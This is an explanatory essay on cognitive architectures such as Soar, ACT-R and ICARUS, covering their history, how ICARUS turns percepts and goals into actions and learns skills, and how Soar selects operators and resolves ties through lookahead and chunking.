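# Cognitive architectures for autonomous agents: how they work, how they compare as models of general intelligence, and their limits in moral decisions

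## What is a cognitive architecture, and what would make one a model of general intelligence?

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories, representations and processes meant to support all of an agent's thinking and acting, whatever the agent knows. An agent is anything that perceives a situation and acts in it, such as a person, a robot or a character in a computer game. The first architectures appeared in the 1970s, according to *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* (Langley, 2017), and researchers have since written many as working programs. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar in the early 1980s. ACT-R, by the psychologist John Anderson, belongs to a family of architectures that began in the late 1970s. Pat Langley's group developed ICARUS later, starting from the problem of acting in a physical world.

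People have used these programs to fly simulated fighter planes, predict reaction times in psychology experiments and run tutoring software in schools. Some have also asked whether a machine with such a structure could make moral decisions. Researchers in the field want one structure to handle chess, driving and conversation. Whether any architecture achieves this depends a good deal on what "general" means, and researchers have used the word in several senses.

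### The building and the furniture

*Cognitive architectures* (Langley, Laird and Rogers, 2009) defines an architecture as whatever stays constant in an agent over time and across applications. This includes the agent's memories, the form in which it stores items in them, and the processes that use and change those items. It excludes the items themselves, so an agent's current beliefs and everything it has learned are not part of its architecture. The paper compares an architecture to that of a house, which includes the foundation, roof and rooms but not the furniture and appliances, which an owner can move or replace.

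There is no neutral list of what belongs to a cognitive architecture. One architecture may include a planning process in its fixed structure, while another leaves planning to knowledge that a programmer writes or the agent acquires. Langley and colleagues point out that this choice matters because it affects what the agent can learn from experience. Two agents that behave in much the same way may differ in what is built into the architecture and what is left to knowledge.

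A cognitive architecture specifies what an agent's memories are, how the agent encodes things in them, and which processes may change them, as well as how its parts communicate. Much ordinary software also has a fixed structure, but most of it is not a cognitive architecture. Langley, in *Cognitive Architectures and General Intelligent Systems*, contrasts the idea with systems of separate modules that pass messages to one another. The design of such a system specifies only the messages, so an engineer can replace one vision module with another without changing the rest. In a cognitive architecture, each design choice limits the later ones. These limits are why the result can be called a theory, since a structure that could accommodate any module would not be a claim about minds. Too many limits would also be a problem, because the agent has to adapt to tasks its designers did not foresee.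 *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) lists balancing structure and flexibility among the hardest design problems.

An architecture with nothing in its memories does nothing, like a computer without programs. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, name three other things that determine behaviour: the goal, the task environment and the agent's knowledge. They point out that if a person's architecture did its job perfectly, an observer could predict what she would do from what she wanted, what she knew and where she was, without mentioning memory or processing. The architecture's effects appear when it falls short, in slips of the tongue, forgotten names and slow answers. On their view, much of psychology is the study of these shortfalls.

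### The parts, by way of a cup of tea

Suppose a woman comes home and wants tea. Her *working memory*, the short-term store of what an agent currently perceives, believes and wants, holds the sight of the kettle, the belief that it is empty and the wish for tea. That wish is a *goal*, a description of a situation she wants to bring about. Her *long-term memory*, whose contents change slowly, holds far more, including the fact that the tea is in the left-hand cupboard, how to work the tap, and the memory that the milk had gone off last Tuesday.

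Some of her long-term knowledge takes the form of *production rules*, if-then rules that can apply when their conditions match working memory. One such rule is "if the goal is tea and the kettle is empty, then fill the kettle." Once she has filled it, working memory changes, so this rule no longer matches and a rule for switching the kettle on does. Each round of matching knowledge to the situation, selecting something and applying it is a *cognitive cycle*. Often several rules match at once, such as when the phone rings while she is making tea, so every architecture needs a way to choose among them. Langley puts the basic operations of human thinking at around 50 to 100 milliseconds each. If a cycle takes about that long, three minutes of making tea takes roughly 1,800 to 3,600 cycles.

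Nearly all of this is *reactive*: the situation calls up a stored response and she carries it out. Now suppose the kettle is broken and she has never made tea without one. She has no stored response for heating the water, so she has to *deliberate*, or weigh alternatives before acting. She might compare the microwave with a pan on the hob by imagining how each would go. Or she might notice that the difference between what she has and what she wants is the temperature of the water, look for an action that removes that difference, and settle on the hob. She then has a smaller goal, which is to get a clean pan. This second method is *means-ends analysis*, and ICARUS and several older systems use versions of it.

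The boundary between reacting and deliberating is less sharp than it looks in the example, since choosing between the kettle rule and the phone rule is already a small comparison. The boundary also moves as an agent learns. Soar and ICARUS can both store the outcome of successful problem solving as new long-term knowledge, so the next time the kettle fails, the agent uses the pan without having to work out the solution again.

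### Newell's complaint

Psychologists had studied nearly every piece of that episode, usually one at a time. Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, commented on all the papers at a symposium on visual information processing. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win*, Newell (1973) explained that he admired the papers but could not put them together. In a few minutes he had listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were then investigating, each with its own stream of experiments. He also listed 24 either-or questions that drove the work, such as nature or nurture, serial or parallel processing, and one memory or two. The title compares this strategy to the parlour game in which a player narrows down the answer with yes-or-no questions. He thought the questions never got settled. He asked his audience to imagine thirty more years of equally good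 papers, with another hundred phenomena and forty more oppositions, and doubted that they would add up to a science of the mind.

Newell traced the problem to the fact that a person can do the same task by quite different methods. A symposium paper by David Klahr examined how fast people can tell the number of dots in a small group. At first, Klahr's analysis showed that each extra dot added 66 milliseconds. When he excluded trials in which the eyes moved and looked at a single subject, each dot added only 25. The first figure had averaged two methods together, and Newell asked whether anyone could be sure that the second reflected only one. If a theory doesn't specify the method, a critic can always propose another that would have produced the same data.

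A theory of the fixed machinery, and above all of its *control structure*, the part that determines which operation comes next, would stop theorists from explaining a result with whatever method happens to fit it. Given that theory, a task and a goal, only a few methods are possible, and each yields definite predictions about time and memory load. Newell knew of just one model of human control processes that was detailed enough, a system of production rules. He recommended building complete models that perform the experimental task. He also suggested that researchers might take one complicated activity, such as chess, and explain all of it. His third proposal, which leads most directly to cognitive architectures, was to keep the many small tasks but build a single program that does all of them and takes in the instructions for each. He thought the program might take a standard intelligence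 test.

Newell admitted to caricature, and he wanted the experiments to continue. His own earlier programs, the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems, and the General Problem Solver, which he built with Herbert Simon, also had limitations that kept them from growing into a general theory of mind. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) describe his later career as an effort to identify and overcome those limitations. But the General Problem Solver already had the essential division of labour, in which a researcher described a problem in the program's notation and general mechanisms then worked on it. For that reason, Taatgen and Anderson's *The Past, Present, and Future of Cognitive Architectures* counts it as one of the earliest proto-architectures. The paper also explains that psychology took the word "architecture" from computer science, which had taken it from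 the design of buildings.

### The claim for Soar

Fourteen years after Newell's paper, Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987), in *SOAR*, presented their program as "an architecture for general intelligence". They intended a system with this architecture to work on the full range of tasks, from the routine to the very hard and open-ended, using whatever problem-solving methods and representations those tasks required. It was also meant to learn about every aspect of the tasks and of its own performance.

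They offered a sample of that range as evidence. Soar had solved a dozen or so small puzzles familiar in artificial intelligence, including the Tower of Hanoi and the sliding-tile eight puzzle. It had handled routine procedures such as finding the root of an equation. It had also reproduced about a quarter of the capabilities of R1, an industrial program of 3,300 rules that configured computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Soar used the same learning mechanism on all of these tasks.

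Laird and colleagues acknowledged that Soar could not yet plan deliberately, acquire a new task by itself, create new ways of representing a task or interact with an external environment. They claimed to have realised general intelligence only in part. They presented Soar as a foundation on which someone might build a generally intelligent system, and Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (1991), in *A preliminary analysis of the Soar architecture*, again wrote of a "basis" for general intelligence. This claim is hard to refute, because when an agent fails at something, the fault may lie in the architecture or in a lack of knowledge that someone could still supply.

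### Explaining people and building agents

The 1987 paper also deliberately left out psychology. It says that Soar was intended as the basis of a psychological theory too, but that this side was not well developed. So although the program grew out of Newell's complaint about psychology, its first large claim was about engineering.

Langley and colleagues describe both aims as legitimate and think they help each other. History supports this, since production rules came from the study of human problem solving and proved useful for building agents. Authors differ in emphasis. *The importance of cognitive architectures*, for instance, defines an architecture as a model of cognition for analysing behaviour across many domains, which is a psychologist's definition. An engineer tests whether the agent does the job, while a psychologist tests whether it does the job the way people do, including the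 delays and mistakes.

TacAir-Soar, a simulated fighter pilot, shows that a program can behave like a person without explaining much about how people think. It flew about 100 aircraft in a military simulation with 3,700 computer-controlled vehicles, took briefings, talked to other pilots in restricted English and, by the standards of the exercise, behaved like a human pilot. Taatgen and Anderson call it a great success of its kind but explain why it settles little about human thought. Its builders derived more than 8,000 production rules from experts, doctrine and tactics, so some of the credit may belong to the builders and experts rather than to Soar. A program that worked entirely differently might have been just as believable. The builders also left Soar's learning mechanism off because the project did not need it, so the model does not explain how pilots acquire their knowledge.

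A mechanism can be useful to an agent but inaccurate as a model of human thinking. Many architectures once kept a *goal stack*, a list of unfinished goals with the current one on top. When the agent achieves a goal, that goal is removed and the one below becomes current. Programmers use the same device in almost every computer language, and it never loses an item, whereas people forget their goals. Altmann and Trafton found that errors in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, depended on how long it had been since the person last used a goal. A model that stored its goals in ordinary memory, where they could be forgotten, predicted the error rates. Anderson and Douglass then tracked people's eyes and found that they had not kept all their goals in mind, but worked out the forgotten ones again by looking at the puzzle. According to Taatgen and Anderson, these findings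 led to the removal of the goal stack from ACT-R, a change that an engineer with a working agent would have had no reason to make.

An architecture can also explain human behavior well without being a capable agent. Langley mentions CAPS, which models the details of human reading, and EPIC, which models the timing of people doing several things at once. Neither has any mechanism for solving problems or learning new structures. Two competing models of a single experiment also fitted human data well, though neither would be much use for other tasks. In the experiment, people choose each day how many workers to assign to an imaginary sugar factory. Wallach and Lebiere's model had two production rules, one for making an initial guess and one for recalling past results. Fum and Stocco later built a rival with five competing strategies, which fitted new data better until a modified two-rule model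 caught up.

### Three meanings of "general"

The plainest meaning of generality is the *range of tasks* an architecture can support. This standard is far too easy to meet because, as Newell and colleagues note, every architecture can be programmed, and programmability alone gives indefinitely flexible behaviour. An office computer does the payroll and plays chess, but nobody concludes that its processor is intelligent. Two further questions make the range of tasks more informative. The first is how much knowledge a programmer had to write for each task. Taatgen and Anderson observe that an architecture has little theoretical significance if all the intelligence is in the added knowledge. The second is whether one agent does all the tasks or a different agent does each. Newell's 1973 proposal called for a single agent that does them all.

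"General" can also mean *able to learn new tasks*. This is more than improving with practice at a task that someone has already set up, which Soar could do in 1987. A volunteer in an experiment reads a page of instructions and starts. Taatgen and Anderson treat this as the ideal for a model too, since an agent that could follow any instructions would need no task-specific knowledge at the outset. They say the requirements include understanding language and, in the end, passing the Turing test, in which a machine's behaviour has to be indistinguishable from a person's.

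The meaning of "general" closest to Newell's original worry is the *range of human behaviour explained*. An architecture that is general in this sense uses one mechanism to account for many findings about people, including what they do badly, without new assumptions for every experiment. Newell and colleagues drew up ten requirements for an architecture of human cognition, from acting in real time to having a sense of self, and other researchers later turned them into a test.

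An architecture can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. Programmers could give it a hundred skills and still leave it unable to learn another. An agent could learn a card game after a million attempts, but no person learns that way. Forgetting why it had entered a room would make an agent a worse assistant, but would count in its favour as a model of people.

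## How does ICARUS turn perception and goals into action?

On each cognitive cycle, an ICARUS agent works out what is true of its surroundings, looks for a stored procedure for reaching its current goal, and carries out the action that procedure specifies. If it has no such procedure, it reasons backward from the goal until it reaches something it can already do. When this works, it stores the solution for reuse.

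The developers of Soar and ACT-R concentrated at first on central cognition and connected the architectures to perception and movement later. ICARUS's developers put acting in an environment first, and Langley attributes many of its differences from the older architectures to this starting point.

### Concepts and skills

ICARUS has two long-term memories, one for concepts and one for skills, whereas most architectures write their procedures and much of their other knowledge as production rules. *Concepts* are defined categories that let the agent recognise a situation or describe a goal. *Skills* are stored ways of achieving a concept, built from simpler skills and actions. Choi grants in *ICARUS' Implications for the Standard Model of Mind* (2017) that a programmer could write both as production rules, but he thinks a shared notation hides the important difference between describing a situation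 and describing an activity that changes it.

Langley's group tested ICARUS in a simulated city with streets, lanes, buildings and other vehicles. Here are one concept and one skill from that city, in simplified notation:

```
CONCEPT  aligned-with-lane (me, lane)
  perceive:   myself, and a lane line at some angle to the car
  must hold:  in-lane (me, lane)
  test:       the angle is between -0.05 and 0.05

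SKILL    get-aligned-in-segment (me, segment)
  perceive:   a lane line at some angle to the car
  requires:   in-lane (me, lane)
  action:     steer by twice the angle
  effect:     aligned-with-lane (me, lane)
```

The angles appear to be in radians, since the lane lines of a cross street have an angle of 1.57. If so, the car counts as aligned when it points within about three degrees of the lane. The definition of this concept uses another concept, in-lane, and the skill's requirements and effects are also expressed as concepts.

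This skill is *primitive*, meaning it ends directly in an action. A higher-level skill has a list of subskills instead. For example, the skill for a driver heading the wrong way down a street has three subskills: get into the U-turn lane, prepare for the turn, and steer round. Concepts also form hierarchies. Langley describes an agent that delivers packages in the city using 15 primitive concepts and 55 higher-level ones, in a hierarchy up to six levels deep. It also has 8 primitive skills and 33 higher-level ones, in a hierarchy of five levels. A programmer can build such hierarchies in ACT-R too, but ICARUS makes them part of the architecture.

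ICARUS has four other memories, whose contents change rapidly. A perceptual buffer holds what the agent currently perceives, and a motor buffer holds the actions it is about to take. Between these buffers are two short-term memories, which other architectures combine into a single working memory. One holds the agent's beliefs, and the other holds its goals and its *intentions*, which are the skills it has committed to using to achieve those goals.

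In ICARUS, every belief and goal must be an instance of a concept in long-term memory, and every intention an instance of a skill. To believe that it is in a particular lane, or to have that as a goal, the agent must have the general concept of being in a lane. Soar and ACT-R connect short-term and long-term memory much more loosely. Under ICARUS's stricter rule, each goal comes with a definition the agent can test against the world, so it can always tell whether it has succeeded. But someone has to write the definitions first, and in the 2006 version, programmers defined all the concepts by hand.

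### One cycle, from percepts to action

At the start of each cycle, the perceptual buffer receives a new description of every object the agent can see. In Langley's example, the agent's car has a speed of 24 and a limit of 25, each lane line has a length, colour and angle, and each building has a street address and a distance. Some other system has already picked out and measured these objects, because ICARUS does not model vision.

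The next step is *conceptual inference*, which works from the bottom up. The architecture matches the simplest concepts against the percepts and adds a belief for each match. Those beliefs may satisfy the definitions of more complex concepts, which produces further beliefs, until nothing more follows. The agent draws all the conclusions its concepts allow, whether or not it needs them for its current goal. Langley's sample of beliefs from one moment of a drive includes six about which buildings are on the right and six about the direction in which something, apparently house numbers, increases. Each set has one belief for every pair among just four buildings.

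The agent also needs a goal, which the researchers supplied in the 2006 driving experiment. According to Choi, ICARUS later gained long-term structures that determine which goals should be active in which situations. The architecture matches these structures against the current situation and uses them to nominate, rank and withdraw goals. When someone steps into the road, a driver with such structures might put stopping ahead of reaching an address, then drop the goal of stopping once the road is clear.

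With beliefs and a goal in place, the architecture turns to its skills, and here it works from the top down. It begins with the goal, finds a skill that achieves it, then one of that skill's subskills, and continues until it reaches a primitive skill with an action. Langley and Choi (2006), in *Learning Recursive Control Programs from Problem Solving*, call this chain a *skill path*. The agent may follow a path only if it is applicable, which involves three conditions:

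- None of the goals along the path is already satisfied.
- The requirements of the primitive skill at the bottom hold.
- The start condition of every skill on the path holds, except for skills the agent was already carrying out on the previous cycle.

The exception matters because many skills take longer than one cycle, and beginning a skill can destroy the condition for beginning it. One of the driving skills, driving-in-segment, shows how. Its goal is for the car to travel properly along a stretch of street, and its four subskills are to get into a lane, centre the car in it, line up with it and straighten the steering wheel. The agent may start this skill only if the car is in the right segment with its wheel straight. Suppose that the car is centred in its lane and the wheel is straight, but the car points slightly to one side. With invented angles, a few cycles might go like this:

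| Cycle | Angle to lane | Wheel | First unsatisfied subskill | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | straight | line up with the lane | steer by 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.07 | turned | line up with the lane | steer by 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.02 | turned | straighten the wheel | straighten |
| 4 | 0.02 | straight | none | none, since the agent has reached the goal |

On the second cycle the wheel is no longer straight, so the agent could not begin driving-in-segment, but it can continue because it was already carrying out the skill. On the third cycle the angle passes the test in the concept's definition, so inference adds the belief that the car is aligned, and the agent moves on to the wheel.

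Two built-in preferences determine what the agent does when it has a choice. Within a skill, it takes the first subskill whose goal is unsatisfied, which lets it respond to changes. If the car drifted off centre on the third cycle, the agent would go back to centring it before straightening the wheel, even though it had already centred it once. When several paths are applicable, the agent prefers the one that shares the most with the previous cycle's path, counting from the top. This keeps it at one task long enough to finish, so a driver halfway through changing lanes doesn't switch to another manoeuvre that has become possible.

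ICARUS also commits to an order for its processes. Inference comes before execution because the agent tests its skills against its beliefs. Problem solving depends on both, since it uses execution to reach subgoals and inference to detect when it has reached them. Choi puts execution and problem solving on a cycle of roughly 50 milliseconds, comparable to the human cognitive cycle, and inference on a faster one.

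### When the agent has no suitable skill

If no applicable path leads from the goal to an action, the agent uses means-ends analysis. Newell and Simon had described this method by 1961, and Langley and Choi adapted it for an agent that acts while it thinks. The agent keeps its unfinished goals on a stack and reasons backward in one of two ways.

The agent first looks for a primitive skill whose effects include the goal. If it finds one that it cannot use yet, it makes that skill's start condition its new subgoal. Langley and Choi call this *skill chaining*. If several skills would work, the agent chooses the one whose start condition has the fewest unsatisfied parts, breaking ties at random. If no skill produces the goal, the agent uses *concept chaining*. The goal is a concept defined by simpler concepts, and the agent takes one of the unsatisfied ones as a subgoal. When it reaches a subgoal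 it can achieve with an applicable skill, it executes the skill immediately and then returns to the next goal on the stack.

Langley and Choi trace the whole procedure in the Blocks World, a standard test domain in which a mechanical hand moves blocks on a table. Block C is on B, B is on A, A is on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is for A to be clear, meaning nothing is on top of it.

1. Lifting B off A would clear A. That skill can start only when B is *unstackable* from A, and it is not, so this becomes the subgoal.
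2. No skill has "unstackable" as an effect, so the agent consults the definition. B has to be on A, B has to be clear, and the hand has to be empty. Only the second part is false, and the agent makes clearing B its subgoal.
3. Lifting C off B would clear B, and the hand can do this straight away. The agent lifts C.
4. B is now clear, but B is still not unstackable, because the hand is holding C. An empty hand becomes the subgoal, and the agent puts C on the table.
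5. B is now unstackable. The agent lifts it, and A is clear.

The fourth step repairs damage caused by the third. The agent had not planned this repair and did not need to, because it looked at the blocks again after each move and noticed that part of the definition had become false.

This trace omits failed attempts. The agent may choose a skill that doesn't lead to its goal or take up subgoals in a bad order. It then records the failure, backtracks and tries another option, and on some problems this search takes a long time. Automated planning researchers have criticised means-ends analysis for this, because it can try the same steps in several orders when the order makes no difference. Langley and Choi reply that the method needs little memory, since the agent retains only the current stack, and lets the agent begin to act before it has a complete plan.

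Langley and Choi acknowledge that acting early is risky, because a physical agent cannot always undo its actions and may end up in a position from which it can't reach the goal. When this happens, their agent stores the choice that caused the trouble and starts the whole problem again, up to a maximum number of attempts. Restarting is easy in a simulator, but a driver who has turned onto a motorway by mistake has to carry on from there.

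### How a solution becomes a skill

Each time the agent achieves a subgoal through problem solving, ICARUS stores a new skill based on the record of the solution. The skill's name is the goal that the agent achieved, and its subskills are the steps that led there, in the order the agent took them. If the agent used skill chaining, the new skill has the same start condition as its first subskill. If it used concept chaining, the start condition consists of the parts of the concept that were already true when the agent began. ICARUS also replaces the particular objects with variables, so the skill applies to blocks or streets that the agent has never encountered.

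The agent learns four skills from the three-block problem. One clears a block by making the block above it unstackable and then lifting that block off. Another makes a block unstackable by clearing it and emptying the hand. Clearing a block therefore involves clearing the block above it, which may involve clearing the one above that. A skill that refers to itself in this way is *recursive*, and the clearing skill works on a tower of any height, although the agent learned it from a tower of three.

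In the city, Langley and Choi gave the agent a destination round a corner to the right. It could already accelerate, slow down and steer, but it had no skill for getting into another street. One primitive skill, steering for a right turn, would put the car in the new street, so the agent reasoned backward from that. It had to be in position at the intersection first, which required the rightmost lane, and to be in that lane properly it had to centre the car and line it up. Having done all this and made the turn, the agent had five new skills, including this one:

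```
SKILL    in-segment (me, new segment)
  start when:  there is a last lane (the rightmost one)
  subskills:   1. in-intersection-for-right-turn (me, intersection)
               2. steer-for-right-turn (me, intersection, new segment)
```

The agent learned this skill through skill chaining. The second subskill is the turn the agent started reasoning from, and the first meets the turn's start condition. The agent also learned the driving-in-segment skill from the four cycles above, through concept chaining. That skill requires a straight steering wheel to start, yet its last step is to straighten the wheel, because the agent began with the wheel straight but turned it to correct the car's position.

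Langley and Choi argue that a learned skill achieves its goal if it runs to completion, assuming that the primitive skills have the effects their definitions state and that nothing outside the agent interferes. They do not claim that every learned skill will run to completion, because the agent may reach a point where the next step is impossible. The assumption of no outside interference fails in ordinary traffic. An agent that executes one step at a time can recover from some disturbances, but it does not look ahead to check whether it can finish a skill before starting it. Langley and Choi propose adding such lookahead.

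### Does the learning help?

Langley and Choi tested the method in three domains. In two of them, the Blocks World and FreeCell, they compared ICARUS with and without learning.

For the Blocks World, the agent started with nine concepts, four primitive skills and one additional concept for each of four types of goal. This knowledge is enough in principle to solve any problem in the domain, but with 20 blocks the program could search for half an hour. The agent received six sets of ten random problems, with 5 blocks in the first set and 30 in the last. It had at most five attempts at each problem, with up to 50 cycles per attempt. The averages come from 200 runs, with the problems in each set given in different orders.

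| Blocks | Cycles, learning on | Cycles, learning off | Computing seconds, on | Computing seconds, off | Solved, on | Solved, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 53 | 4 | 9 | 99.7% | 95.8% |
| 10 | 14 | 85 | 7 | 41 | 99.7% | 85.7% |
| 20 | 10 | 92 | 16 | 149 | 99.7% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 12 | 96 | 41 | 344 | 99.5% | 82.6% |

With learning on, the agent needed fewer cycles for 30 blocks than it had first needed for 5, because it had acquired the recursive skills early and could reuse them. The figures for the agent without learning level off mainly because it gave up on the hardest problems, so they understate how much search those problems would have taken.

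Learning did not stop ICARUS from slowing down as the number of objects grew. Dividing seconds by cycles gives about 0.2 seconds per cycle with 5 blocks and 3.5 seconds with 30. Langley and Choi attribute the slowdown to matching against more objects, which both versions of the program have to do. Because ICARUS draws every possible conclusion on every cycle, each object in view adds computing time. Computers are faster now than in 2006, but the slowdown could still be a problem for an agent in a busy street, where there are many objects to see.

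The second domain was FreeCell, a solitaire game in which the player can see all the cards from the start. The agent had 24 concepts and 12 primitive skills, and it played 20 deals at each of five sizes, from 8 cards to 24 (a full game has 52). Langley and Choi averaged the results over 300 sets of deals. Learning helped overall, but at 20 cards the agent performed about equally well with and without it. Deals of that size often require moves from one column to another that smaller deals don't, so the agent had no skills for them and had to search. On the 24-card deals, it used what it had learned from that search and solved about 80 percent, compared with roughly 50 percent without learning. The learned skills carried over to more objects of a familiar kind, but a new kind of move sent the agent back to problem solving, a limit that is clearer in FreeCell than in the Blocks World.

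The driving test was much smaller and included no runs with learning switched off. The agent had 41 concepts and 19 primitive skills, and it attempted one right-turn task five times in each of ten sets of trials. The cycles it spent on planning fell almost to nothing. The cycles it spent on driving rose slightly because, on the first trial, the car happened to roll toward its destination while the agent was still planning, which left less distance to drive. Langley and Choi report that the learned skills also seemed to work on streets with more lanes, but give no figures. They describe the skills as relatively simple and say that human driving knowledge is far more complex.

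In all three domains, the agent relied heavily on concepts that programmers had defined. It breaks goals down by following those definitions, so the way they are written affects the structure of the skills it learns. Without a definition of "unstackable", for example, clearing a tower would have been a different problem for the agent. Langley and Choi compared ICARUS only with itself, so their comparison doesn't show how it would have done against other planning or learning programs.

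Langley and Choi found that the skills the agent learned for the Tower of Hanoi looked sensible but solved the puzzle only about half the time. In the other runs, the agent moved the smallest disc to the wrong peg and got stuck. This happened because one skill had a variable in its body that did not appear in its name, which left the choice of peg open. Langley and Choi point out that people often make the same mistake at first but learn to avoid it. The 2006 version of ICARUS also could not represent an activity like playing a piano piece, in which the agent aims to do something over a period of time rather than reach a particular final situation.

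### From one memory to several

ICARUS was first proposed with a single long-term memory rather than separate concepts and skills. In *An Integrated Cognitive Architecture for Autonomous Agents*, Langley, Thompson and colleagues (1990) suggested that this memory could hold an agent's knowledge of objects, plans and movements, and that one process, classification, could underlie all its abilities. On this view, an agent recognises a ball, solves a problem or throws something by finding the stored category that fits best.

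The 1990 design had three components, which worked in parallel on the shared memory. Labyrinth recognised objects and stored them, Daedalus generated plans, and Maeander turned the steps of a plan into movements. All three relied on categories with probabilities attached. In an example with a basketball, a softball and a tennis ball, one category covers the two smaller balls. Its members are always soft and medium-sized, and are equally likely to be white or green. The agent formed these categories by itself from the objects it encountered. By 2006, yes-or-no concepts written by a programmer had replaced them.

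Daedalus resembled the later version more closely. It learned from successful attempts at solving problems, as Langley and Allen describe in *A Unified Framework for Planning and Learning*. The 1990 design also included *drives*, structures in long-term memory that add a goal in response to conditions such as hunger or extreme fatigue, and that may interrupt whatever the agent is doing. Langley, Thompson and colleagues thought drives should play a major part in controlling behaviour, but called them the least specified aspect of the architecture.

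*A Value-Driven Architecture for Intelligent Behavior* describes a later version of ICARUS that calculated an internal reward to evaluate its activities and used this reward in a highway-driving task. This version already had separate long-term memories for concepts and skills. The agent repaired the conditions of skills that failed and abandoned skills that it expected to bring little reward. Choi cites 2002 work by Daniel Shapiro and Langley as the earliest version in the current line and says it included *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent adjusts its choices according to the rewards that follow them.

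In the 2006 version, the agent's goals became the main guide to action. Each higher-level skill now had to specify the concept it achieved, which earlier hierarchical skills had not done. This made the new learning method possible, because the agent could now store a solution under the goal it achieved. *A Unified Cognitive Architecture for Physical Agents* (Langley and Choi, 2006) presented the whole design with a driving example and compared it with qualitative findings about human thought. *Acquisition of hierarchical reactive skills in a unified cognitive architecture* (2009) still treated means-ends analysis and the storage of new skills as two extensions to a framework for reactive execution.

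Choi and Langley trace the architecture's development in *Evolution of the Icarus Cognitive Architecture* (*Cognitive Systems Research*, 2018). Choi's 2017 paper counts goal reasoning among the architecture's commitments. Goal reasoning does the job that drives were meant to do in 1990. Choi argued that the proposed standard model of the mind should include goal reasoning, the split between concepts and skills, the use of defined concepts in short-term memory and the hierarchical organisation of knowledge. By then, researchers had also built variants of ICARUS that learned skills by watching demonstrations, formed new concepts, or kept a memory of past episodes. The main version no longer had any mechanism for learning from reward.

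## How do Soar and ACT-R choose the next step?

Soar and ACT-R choose the next step with production rules, whereas an ICARUS agent follows a path from its goal down through stored skills. When several rules match, Soar gathers everything they imply about the available options and then picks one option by a fixed procedure. If the rules don't settle the choice, the agent treats it as a new problem to solve. ACT-R instead runs a single matching rule, usually the one with the highest utility. Much of an ACT-R agent's speed and accuracy depends on how well its memory supplies the facts the rules need.

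### How Soar selects an operator

A Soar agent acts by selecting *operators*, which are single steps. A step may be external, such as turning a robot, or internal, such as adding two numbers or looking up a fact. In the tea-making example, one rule both recognised the empty kettle and filled it. A Soar programmer would split this into several rules. One proposes filling the kettle when it is empty, others compare this with the agent's other options, and another fills the kettle if the agent selects that operator. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* contrasts this with rule-based systems that select and fire one rule at a time. In Soar, a programmer can add a new reason against an operator without changing the rule that proposes it.

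Soar's version of the cognitive cycle, the decision cycle, has five phases:

1. **Input.** New information from the senses and from long-term memory enters working memory.
2. **Proposal.** Every rule that matches fires, in parallel with the others, until no more rules match. These rules draw inferences, propose operators and create *preferences*, which express how good an operator is, either by itself or compared with another.
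3. **Decision.** A fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator.
4. **Application.** The rules for that operator fire and change working memory.
5. **Output.** Any commands go to the motor system.

In Soar, all the matching rules fire, so the competition is between operators rather than rules. A proposal for an operator lasts only as long as its conditions hold. If a robot has proposed moving forward because its path is clear, the proposal disappears when something blocks the path. But the changes an operator makes last until another operator undoes them. A robot counting the objects in a room needs this persistence, or it would lose the count as soon as it looked away.

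The Soar manual sets out the decision procedure in eight steps:

1. If exactly one operator is *required*, and it is not also *prohibited*, it wins at once.
2. Otherwise, the procedure collects every operator with an *acceptable* preference, which a proposal rule normally supplies.
3. It removes prohibited operators.
4. It removes *rejected* operators.
5. It removes any operator that is *worse* than another candidate.
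6. If any remaining operators are *best*, it removes all the others.
7. It removes *worst* operators, unless that would leave none.
8. If the remaining operators are all *indifferent*, meaning that it does not matter which one the agent takes, it picks one, by default at random.

From the fourth step on, the procedure stops as soon as only one candidate remains. The order of the steps sometimes matters. If one rule marks operator B as best and another marks A as better than B, the agent selects A, because the fifth step removes B before the sixth step takes the "best" mark into account. According to the manual, this is counterintuitive, but a direct comparison between two options should outweigh a judgement about only one of them.

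### Breaking a tie by looking ahead

*Part V* of the Soar tutorial, on planning, uses a puzzle with a three-gallon jug and a five-gallon jug. The agent can fill a jug, empty it or pour its contents into the other, and it must end up with exactly one gallon in the small jug.

Suppose that each jug holds three gallons, so the small one is full and the large one has room for two more. The rules propose four operators: fill the large jug, pour the small jug into the large one, empty the small jug, and empty the large one. Suppose also that the programmer has included a rule that rejects emptying a jug while either jug has room. Filling and pouring remain, and no preference favors either, so the agent reaches a *tie impasse*. It does not choose at random, because neither operator has an indifferent preference. According to the tutorial, programmers should use that preference only when they know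 that neither option is better, not when they don't know which is.

The agent can resolve the tie as follows:

1. The architecture creates a *substate*, a new area of working memory linked to the original state. It contains the reason for the impasse and the two tied operators. The agent's problem is now to find out which operator is better.
2. A general-purpose rule proposes evaluating each of the tied operators. The order makes no difference, so these proposals are indifferent and Soar picks one at random. Say it picks the evaluation of pouring.
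3. No rule can evaluate pouring directly. This causes another impasse, and the architecture creates a second substate below the first. Rules copy the jugs and their contents into it.
4. In this copy, the agent selects pouring and applies it with the ordinary rules for pouring. Two gallons go into the large jug, and one stays in the small jug.
5. The imagined state matches the goal, so the agent records a success. Another rule turns this into a best preference for pouring in the original state.
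6. The decision procedure now has a winner. The agent selects pouring, and the architecture deletes both substates.

The tutorial warns that the copy must include the jugs themselves. If the substate shared its jugs with the original state, an imagined pour would change the agent's record of how much water there really is.

If the agent had evaluated filling first, it would have simulated two full jugs. That state is neither a success nor an obvious failure, so the agent would have kept looking ahead and might have reached more ties. An agent with little relevant knowledge can spend a long time looking ahead. Programmers can add rules that monitor the time and accept a poor or random choice when it runs short.

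### How chunking turns the answer into a rule

When the best preference for pouring reaches the original state, *chunking* compiles the reasoning behind it into a new rule. Chunking works backward from the preference to the rule that created it, and looks at what that rule tested. Anything that belonged to the original state becomes a condition of the new rule. If the rule tested something that arose in a substate, chunking goes back to the rule that created that, and continues until it has traced everything to the original state. It also replaces particular objects with variables. In this case the new rule would look roughly like this:

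```
IF    the task is the water-jug puzzle
      the goal is one gallon in the three-gallon jug
      the three-gallon jug is full
      the five-gallon jug has room for two gallons
      a proposed operator pours the first jug into the second
THEN  that operator is best
```

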